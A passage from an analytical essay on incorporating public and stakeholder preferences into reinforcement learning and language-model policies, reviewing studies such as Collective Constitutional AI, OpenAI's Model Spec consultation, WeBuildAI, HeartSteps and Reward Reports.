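A policy can also win a majority even if everyone in a minority group votes against it. In the most unequal condition, the learned policy won 84 of 148 votes against the strict egalitarian rule. These votes came from 37 groups with one rich player each, so all 37 rich players could have been among the 64 who voted against it. Koster and colleagues chart the votes of rich and poor players separately, but their table gives only the combined counts. They note that designers could add protections for particular groups to the objective, but someone would have to decide, before any vote, which groups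 deserve them.

### A policy trained on total earnings

In a later study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) rewarded the policy for the total amount that players kept over the whole game and did not train it on votes.

The game starts with a common pool of 200 units. In each round, the policy hands out units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200. If each player receives 50 and they return 14, 0, 0 and 28, the 42 returned units grow to 58.8, and the pool shrinks by over two thirds in one round. The pool stays full only if the players together keep no more than about 29% of what they receive.

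As before, the policy was trained with neural networks that imitated people, and new groups of people then played under it. With equal shares for everyone, 5% of games reached the fortieth round with all four players still active. When shares were proportional to what players had returned in the previous round, 60% of games lasted that long, but never with all four players, because anyone who once returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under the learned policy, 65% of games lasted that long, more than half of them with all four players. When players returned nothing, this policy typically cut them off for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer.

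The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates this policy. It mixes equal and proportional shares, with the following weight on equal shares:

weight = (pool / 200)^22

The weight is about 0.32 with 190 units in the pool but only 0.002 with 150, so the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

In a comparison with 80 groups under each policy, a retrained version of the learned policy produced higher total earnings than the simple rule but divided them less equally. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. Total earnings were therefore an incomplete proxy for what players wanted. Training on their ratings or votes might have produced a different policy.

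The instructions may explain some of this preference. Players under the simple rule read how it worked, while players under the learned policy read only that it aimed to let everyone earn as much as possible. Each group also rated only the policy it played under, so nobody chose between the two. Giving some groups a fuller explanation of the learned policy would have helped separate the effect of the policy from the effect of its description.

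More recent work still studies allocation rather than voting. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks in which every participant is also a local pool, and examines how equal and proportional rules affect cooperation, sustainability and inequality.

### Public statements as training principles

Players in these games voted on a finished policy, whereas Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked members of the public for the principles that a language model should follow. They built on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which a language model judges pairs of replies according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model's judgements replace human raters' judgements about harmful replies.

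*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that such a list is easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of hired raters. But several people still have to act between a participant's statement and a change in the model:

| Step | Result | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit participants | 1,002 US adults who had heard of generative AI | Researchers |
| Provide examples | 21 statements | Researchers |
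| Propose statements and vote | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes | Participants |
| Remove unsuitable statements | 275 left | Researchers |
| Select by agreement | 95 separate ideas | Participants' votes, under a rule and cut-off chosen by researchers |
| Merge and reword | A list of principles | Researchers |
| Compare replies by these principles | Training data | A language model |
| Train the new model | A changed policy | Researchers, with the standard settings |

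The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let the researchers balance it by race. On the online platform Polis, participants could agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. They had to cast at least 30 votes, or vote on every available statement, before they could add their own.

The researchers removed three quarters of the statements, many of which were duplicates or nonsense. Other removals required more judgement. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution alone cannot give a model the means to do so. This was a reasonable technical decision, but it meant that the principles would not have reflected a demand for such reports even if it had been popular.

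The researchers usually changed the wording only slightly. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In the orchard study, 21 people had applied almost as many different definitions of respect, so the effect of this principle still depends heavily on how the language model interprets it. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

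### Agreement across opinion groups

To select the statements, Huang and colleagues did not simply count votes. They first used the pattern of votes to divide participants into opinion groups, of which they found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to more than the stated 1,002 participants.) They then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus:

consensus = share agreeing in the first group × share agreeing in the second group

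Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group agree with a statement. About 76% of all participants agree, but the consensus score is only 0.38, so the statement would fail to reach the cut-off of 0.723. A statement can pass only if more than 72.3% of each group agrees. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which is somewhat misleading, since even a large overall majority cannot pass a principle that the smaller group rejects.

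This protection covers only the groups that the algorithm finds. If 50 people in the smaller group all reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, the score is still 0.87. Those 50 could be the people the principle affects most. The rule also lets a group block a principle but not add one, so a small community that needs a particular safeguard has to convince most people in both groups.

The final list includes one principle of this kind, favouring replies that are accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities. So a majority can support a minority's needs, at least when the majority gives up little by doing so. Disagreement was fairly low in general, with a median consensus score of 0.70 across all the statements. Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own, which they thought would make the training more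 likely to work. They did not base it on a judgement about how much agreement is enough.

### How the trained models differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard constitution, using the same data, settings and random seeds. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

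The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and hired raters found them about equally helpful. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. This is some evidence against the fear that public input would make a model more hostile to minorities. However, the test measures stereotypes in answers to ambiguous questions, not whether members of these groups were satisfied with the model.

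The raters also compared how harmful the models were. The scores differed by 22 points, which was just enough to be statistically significant and means the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues label the scores harmfulness in their table but harmlessness in their text, so it is unclear which model did better.

Although the public model was trained on principles from a representative sample, its answers to opinion survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans than the standard model's, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more frequent refusals to give an opinion. If so, the result fits the principles, since people who want an impartial assistant aren't asking it to repeat their own views.

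The clearest changes in behaviour appear in individual examples. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Two of the researchers had read both constitutions and written prompts to bring out differences, so these examples show that the models could differ but not how often they did.

The study also did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) still describes how closely such models follow a specific principle as an open question. With only one model per constitution, the effect of the public's values is also hard to separate from the effect of the wording. A third model, trained on the standard principles reworded in the same positive style, would have helped separate them. Still, the study traces people's statements through to a newly trained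 model, and the controlled comparison makes it likely that the constitution caused the differences.

### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, but they could explain their answers in their native language. The process ran as follows:

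1. OpenAI selected prompts on which people might disagree and generated four replies to each.
2. Participants ranked the replies to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices.
3. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.
4. Where the rankings differed most, either a researcher or another language model proposed changes to the text.
5. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted, postponed or rejected each proposal.

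On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. This may overstate how well the Spec matches their views. GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the replies, had already been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings could have matched theirs for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Repeating the ranking with an altered Spec, or with none, would show how much of the agreement depends on the text.

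Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, OpenAI changed the wording on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI explains that its reviewers considered risks that participants could not see in single conversations, such as mass political manipulation, as well as safety policy and product changes already under way.

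These are good reasons not to adopt every popular proposal. They also mean that the consultation provided what Coyne would call evidence rather than authority, because the company could overrule any answer. OpenAI says that changes are less likely for rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so public input has the least influence on the rules that override all others.

The participants never saw the proposed changes, so nobody checked whether the new wording expressed what they had meant. The exercise also didn't test whether majorities harm minorities. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. It has published the data, so others could look for groups whose views consistently differed from the average.

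OpenAI did not report retraining a model on the revised Spec, so the consultation's only documented effect is the changed text. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, but concedes in the Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec much better than its best system of May 2024, but this was six months before the consultation's changes and so cannot show their effect. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a further update in August 2026, with clearer principles for conversations with teenagers and a new section on being clear about capabilities, but mention no public consultation.

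The closest exercise from 2026 is *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), a dataset for measuring what people value in a model's replies. It combines contested prompts with rubrics, explicit criteria for judging a reply, derived from participants' answers. Scores based on these rubrics predicted human rankings that the researchers had set aside for testing, and revealed differences between models in the GPT-5 family. Researchers could use the same scores to compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on the Spec as it stood before a consultation and the other on the Spec as it stood afterwards.

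## Evidence from participatory projects and deployed systems

A food-donation project in Pittsburgh tried to bring people's views into everyday decisions, whereas the consultations on language models collected views before a model went into use. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Employees called dispatchers choose a recipient for each donation, and volunteers deliver it.

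A dispatcher may handle over 100 donations on a busy day and often chooses whichever recipient is convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer, but it can mean longer drives, because donors are often in wealthier areas. Lee and colleagues asked the people involved to settle this trade-off.

### Models that vote on donations

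The 23 participants were donors, volunteers, staff of recipient organisations and employees of 412 Food Rescue. The process had five steps:

1. The researchers chose features that people had often mentioned in earlier interviews and that had reliable data, such as distance, poverty rate and the time since a recipient's last donation.
2. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, and an algorithm fitted a weight for each feature to the answers.
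3. Participants who wanted more control wrote their own scoring rule.
4. Participants looked at their models and some example decisions, and chose the model that best matched their beliefs.
5. For every new donation, each person's model ranks all the recipients, and Borda count combines the rankings.

With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Suppose a volunteer's model ranks a nearby pantry first, a shelter second and a distant pantry third. Two recipients' models rank them in the opposite order, and a donor's model ranks the shelter first, the nearby pantry second and the distant pantry third. The shelter wins with 5 points, against 4 for the distant pantry and 3 for the nearby one. The dispatcher sees these scores, along with each option's average rank within each stakeholder group, and makes the final decision.

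On records of past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. This test can't show whether volunteers would sign up for the drives the algorithm recommends. Participants trusted the algorithm and considered it fair, but they had all helped to build it. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by a team that included some of the same researchers, reports that many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons and that their models predicted comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy.

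The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually know nothing about the delivery process and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Participants volunteered in response to an email, and all but one were white.

WeBuildAI's models rank recipients for one donation at a time. This is not reinforcement learning, because no algorithm searches for the policy with the highest return over a trajectory. Each allocation still affects later ones, since a pantry that has just received food needs the next delivery less. The feature for the time since the last donation partly accounts for this, but participants have to judge for themselves how much it should matter.

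The project nevertheless became a template, probably because it covers every step from interviews to a recommendation that a dispatcher can use. People answer a limited number of questions, and their models then vote on every donation. The models vote with rankings, which also need no common scale of utility. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same arrangement for AI systems assembled from many people's models, but does not implement it. Ariel Procaccia, who worked on WeBuildAI, later helped develop the rules for voting over all possible policies. Those rules avoid a problem with having models vote separately at each step. For example, if some residents want a short, strict lockdown and others want a long, mild one, weekly votes could produce a sequence of restrictions that nobody wanted.

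### Values that shift during the questions

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, studied 80 research papers that reported participatory methods and interviewed 12 of their authors. Seven interviewees worked at universities, three in industry, one at a non-profit and one in the public sector. The papers show how limited participation usually was:

| What the project did | Papers out of 80 |
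|---|---|
| Asked stakeholders for preferences or values, for example in surveys or interviews | 68 |
| Worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Took stakeholders' advice on the model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community members throughout the project | 3 |
| Allowed stakeholders to rule out AI | 0 |

Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One interviewee in industry said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". The sample comes from the proceedings of computing conferences, so it may not represent what public agencies do.

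An interviewee who had worked on a resource-allocation system said that many stakeholders finished the questions with very different priorities than they started with. For example, someone might start by caring only about access to nearby resources, then wonder during the comparisons whether poverty should count too. The interviewee likened modelling such values to "trying to hit a moving target". This is one researcher's recollection rather than a measurement, but some participants in the orchard study also revised their definition of respect partway through.

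Such a shift is a problem for any method that fits one set of weights to all of a person's answers. Suppose a participant chooses the nearer of two pantries in 50 comparisons, then changes their mind and chooses the poorer one in 50 similar comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 100 answers gives the two options equal returns, as if the participant had been indifferent throughout. Repeating some early questions at the end would reveal the change, so the designer could ask about it. The later answers may reflect a better understanding of other people's needs, or the answers the participant thought were expected. Lee and colleagues likewise found that the method of building a model may influence the beliefs people express.

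People's preferences can also change after they answer the questions. Delgado and colleagues warn that a model trained on someone's answers can become outdated while it continues to vote on their behalf. Asking again could help, but *The Right to AI* (2025) cautions that repeated consultations without tangible results may cause "participation fatigue". It would make sense to ask again mainly when the answers could still change the policy.

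### When none of the options is acceptable

In 2011, San Francisco's public school district introduced an algorithm that assigned places by satisfying families' rankings of schools as well as capacity allowed, with priority for some groups and a lottery to break ties. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. By 2018 it had voted to redesign the system, which had made segregation worse. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, interviewed parents and studied policy documents to find out why.

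They argue that ranking favours families with more resources. Families could choose among 72 elementary schools, and researching them took time because it involved touring schools and searching disorganised websites. Better-off families also had more realistic options, since a parent without a car or time for a long commute could not use a distant school that had no bus route.

Families also cannot reject the whole list by ranking it. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted high-quality programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities to get a good education. Families cannot express that demand by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

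Comparisons of trajectories have the same limitation. If two lockdown plans both close the schools and this lowers their returns equally, the loss cancels out in the Bradley–Terry model. A parent who finds both plans unacceptable can't show it by choosing between them. An answer of "neither is acceptable" would at least alert the designers, though they would still have to ask what was wrong. The lung allocation exercise also asked people to weigh attributes chosen in advance.

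Robertson and Salehi propose several remedies:

- Families could give weights to qualities such as distance from home or language programmes instead of ranking schools.
- They could also help to set the system's rules, such as the order of the priority groups.
- Public discussion could decide which qualities and rules are open to choice, with help from tools that show the likely effects of a change.
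- Organisers could keep the time commitment small and deal with obstacles such as transport and childcare.

The first remedy would not solve the problem by itself, because someone still has to draw up the list of qualities. The case for simulation tools is stronger. In 2014, a doctoral candidate showed the district's decision-makers simulations of a proposal to give local students priority over those from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations showed that the change would hinder fair access, and the district rejected it, but families had no such tool.

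The evidence from San Francisco applies only partly to shared policies, because families there were competing for school places for their own children, whereas a lockdown applies to the whole town. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust when stakeholders have fairly equal power, citing WeBuildAI. I doubt that power was fairly equal in that case, because food pantries depend on the donations that 412 Food Rescue's staff hand out.

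### Inspecting trade-offs in a sequential model

MDPvis, a tool for wildfire policy, comes closer to providing what the families lacked. *Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (McGregor, 2022) describes it as a visual interface for a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions in reinforcement learning. When a user changes the reward function, the software finds a new policy and shows how the results are distributed over time, along with images of the simulated landscape. It also records earlier settings so the user can go back and compare.

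McGregor chose this design because most people don't know how to write their interests as a reward function, but they can change a number, see which fires the new policy would fight, and decide whether that is what they meant. In the wildfire simulator, changing the stakeholder from homeowners to naturalists switches the recommendation from suppressing all fires to letting all of them burn.

A small example shows how such a switch can happen. Suppose letting a fire burn does 4 units of harm through smoke and 6 units of good for the forest. If smoke has weight w and the forest has weight 1 − w, the best policy lets the fire burn when 6(1 − w) > 4w, or w < 0.6. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.5 does not change the decision, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 reverses it for every fire of this kind. People who only answer a survey about weights would not learn this, and the average of their weights could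 fall just to one side of the threshold.

If a policy takes hours to train, designers could train several in advance, like the short lists of policies that cover many welfare functions. McGregor reports no experiment on whether MDPvis helps people express their interests, and he concedes that such interfaces do not determine who has the power to decide.

He also describes JointReview, which helped judges award prizes from a $5 million purse in an AI competition. More than 30 judges ranked entries, and an algorithm combined their rankings into a suggested order. A smaller panel could drag entries up or down and see how far each change departed from the judges' rankings. The panel advanced most, but not all, of the algorithm's choices. The same kind of display could show residents how much each group loses when they adjust a compromise, although the panel was deciding on a single ranking rather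 than a policy.

### Continual learning from reward

Other systems change their policies without anyone's input. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed system should keep updating its policy if it still receives a reliable reward signal and the world is too complex for it to find an optimal policy. They object to the usual practice of keeping a policy fixed until its performance declines and people decide to retrain it, and argue that the learning system should determine when and how to update.

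Cursor Tab suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. It learns from whether users accept its suggestions, and each cycle of deployment and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

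The other production example is Lyft, whose system for matching drivers with riders began to learn from real-time results in 2021. Lyft tested it by switching between policies in live operation. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, annual revenue rose by more than $30 million, and pickup times improved. The published figures don't show how much of these gains frequent retraining could have achieved without continual learning.

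Behdin and colleagues include changing goals among their reasons for continual learning, and note that stakeholders' priorities may shift after deployment. But they don't rate changing goals as the main reason in any of their three case studies. Learning from the existing reward helps least in the third case study, which concerns robots trained in simulation.

Suppose a ride service's reward is the number of completed rides. One way of matching riders with drivers completes 100 rides an hour, all in the city centre, while another completes 95, including 20 in outlying districts. A policy that learns from this reward will choose the first. The city then decides that a ride in an outlying district should count one and a half times. The second way is now worth 75 + 20 × 1.5 = 105 to the city, compared with 100 for the first, but its reward is still 95. Further learning will only strengthen the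 policy's preference for the first way, and the reward will not show that it no longer matches the city's standard.

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to rewards that "can be trusted", so it doesn't cover this case. The system can't detect from the reward when it is no longer trustworthy. Once someone changes the reward, a continual learner may well adapt faster than a policy that has to wait for retraining. Continual learning can therefore replace some retraining, but someone still has to find out what people want.

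The conclusion is different when the reward comes directly from the people whose wishes have changed. If programmers start to dislike long suggestions, they can reject them, and Cursor Tab will learn from the rejections. A colleague who later has to maintain the code has no such influence, and neither does a resident of an outlying district who has given up requesting rides.

### Revisions between health trials

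Health researchers often cannot change an algorithm's design during a trial, because doing so could invalidate the results. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which an algorithm learns during a deployment, and researchers then analyse the data and revise the algorithm before the next one. The paper's main example is HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages physical activity and has been deployed four times.

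The first deployment, with sedentary adults, used no learning algorithm. At each decision point, it sent an activity suggestion with 60% probability. The researchers recorded participants' steps over the next 30 minutes and estimated the effect of the suggestions.

The second was for people with mildly high blood pressure, and a learning algorithm chose when to send walking suggestions. Each person provided too little data to learn long-term effects reliably, so the researchers estimated these from the first deployment and added them to the reward:

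reward = log(steps in the next 30 minutes) + estimated long-term value

The logarithm means that going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This may suit a programme for inactive people, but it is also a value judgement, and participants could have been consulted about it.

The algorithm kept some randomness in its choices, which probably reduced the immediate benefit but made the data more useful for later revisions. For example, an analyst can use the first deployment's data to estimate the short-term result of always sending a suggestion, by giving each outcome that followed a suggestion a weight of 1/0.6 and the others no weight. This would be impossible if the programme had never sent suggestions in some situations. Analysts can also score the same records with a new reward, but only if the records include the outcomes that people now care about.

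Across the deployments, the scientific team removed ineffective suggestions, added sensors, and changed the target population and the desired outcomes, including the reward. An early plan for the fifth deployment uses participants' daily commitment to being active as the reward. These revisions address changed goals, a problem that continual learning does not solve. However, Gazi and colleagues attribute the revisions to the scientific team and describe no vote or survey in which participants chose the new reward.

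### Reward Reports

When a team changes a reward between deployments, outsiders need a way to find out what changed and why. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) provides a template for the Reward Reports introduced earlier. The template's six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the system's relationship with institutions and stakeholders, its technical implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance.

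In the section on purpose, designers state which measures they put into the reward and which they only monitor. In the ride example, they could list rides in outlying districts among the monitored measures, so they would see a fall in those rides even while the reward rose. Another section covers whether and how stakeholders can contest the system's decisions.

The maintenance section says how often the designers will revisit the report and which events require an earlier review. A safety measure crossing a set limit could be one such event. Another could be a demand for an audit from a stakeholder group that has the power to make one. The section also contains a changelog, which records each update, its date and the reasons for it. An entry for the pandemic policy might read:

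> On 3 March, we raised the penalty for restrictions from 0.1 to 0.15 after the shop owners' association requested an audit. We expect fewer days at stage 4 and will check hospital overload after 60 days.

The template has no separate field for who requested a change, although the reasons for an update could include it. Adding one would be easy and would show whether some groups' requests regularly lead to changes while others' do not.

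Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, after corresponding with its designers. It raises questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model and which stakeholders can veto its public operation. The example shows that the template can apply to a real system, but it doesn't show that a report has led anyone to change a system. A changelog's accuracy also depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and recording a reason for an update doesn't show that the update worked.

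### The missing field test

None of these sources describes a deployed reinforcement learning policy that someone revised from stakeholders' stated preferences and then tested to measure the effect of the revision. The closest cases each lack something:

| Case | Reinforcement learning in real use | Source of the change | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | No | Participants' comparisons and rules | Fairer allocation on past data |
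| Cursor Tab | Yes | Users' acceptance of suggestions | Fewer suggestions, higher acceptance rate |
| Lyft | Yes | Results of matching drivers with riders | More rides and revenue |
| HeartSteps | Yes, from the second deployment | The scientific team | None reported for the change of reward alone |

Comparing successive versions of HeartSteps would not fill the gap, because the participants and other parts of the programme changed along with the reward. In a future deployment, researchers could instead ask people like the intended users what they want from the programme, revise the reward accordingly and randomly assign participants to the old or revised reward. They could then compare the two groups' activity and ask participants whether the programme had served their goals.
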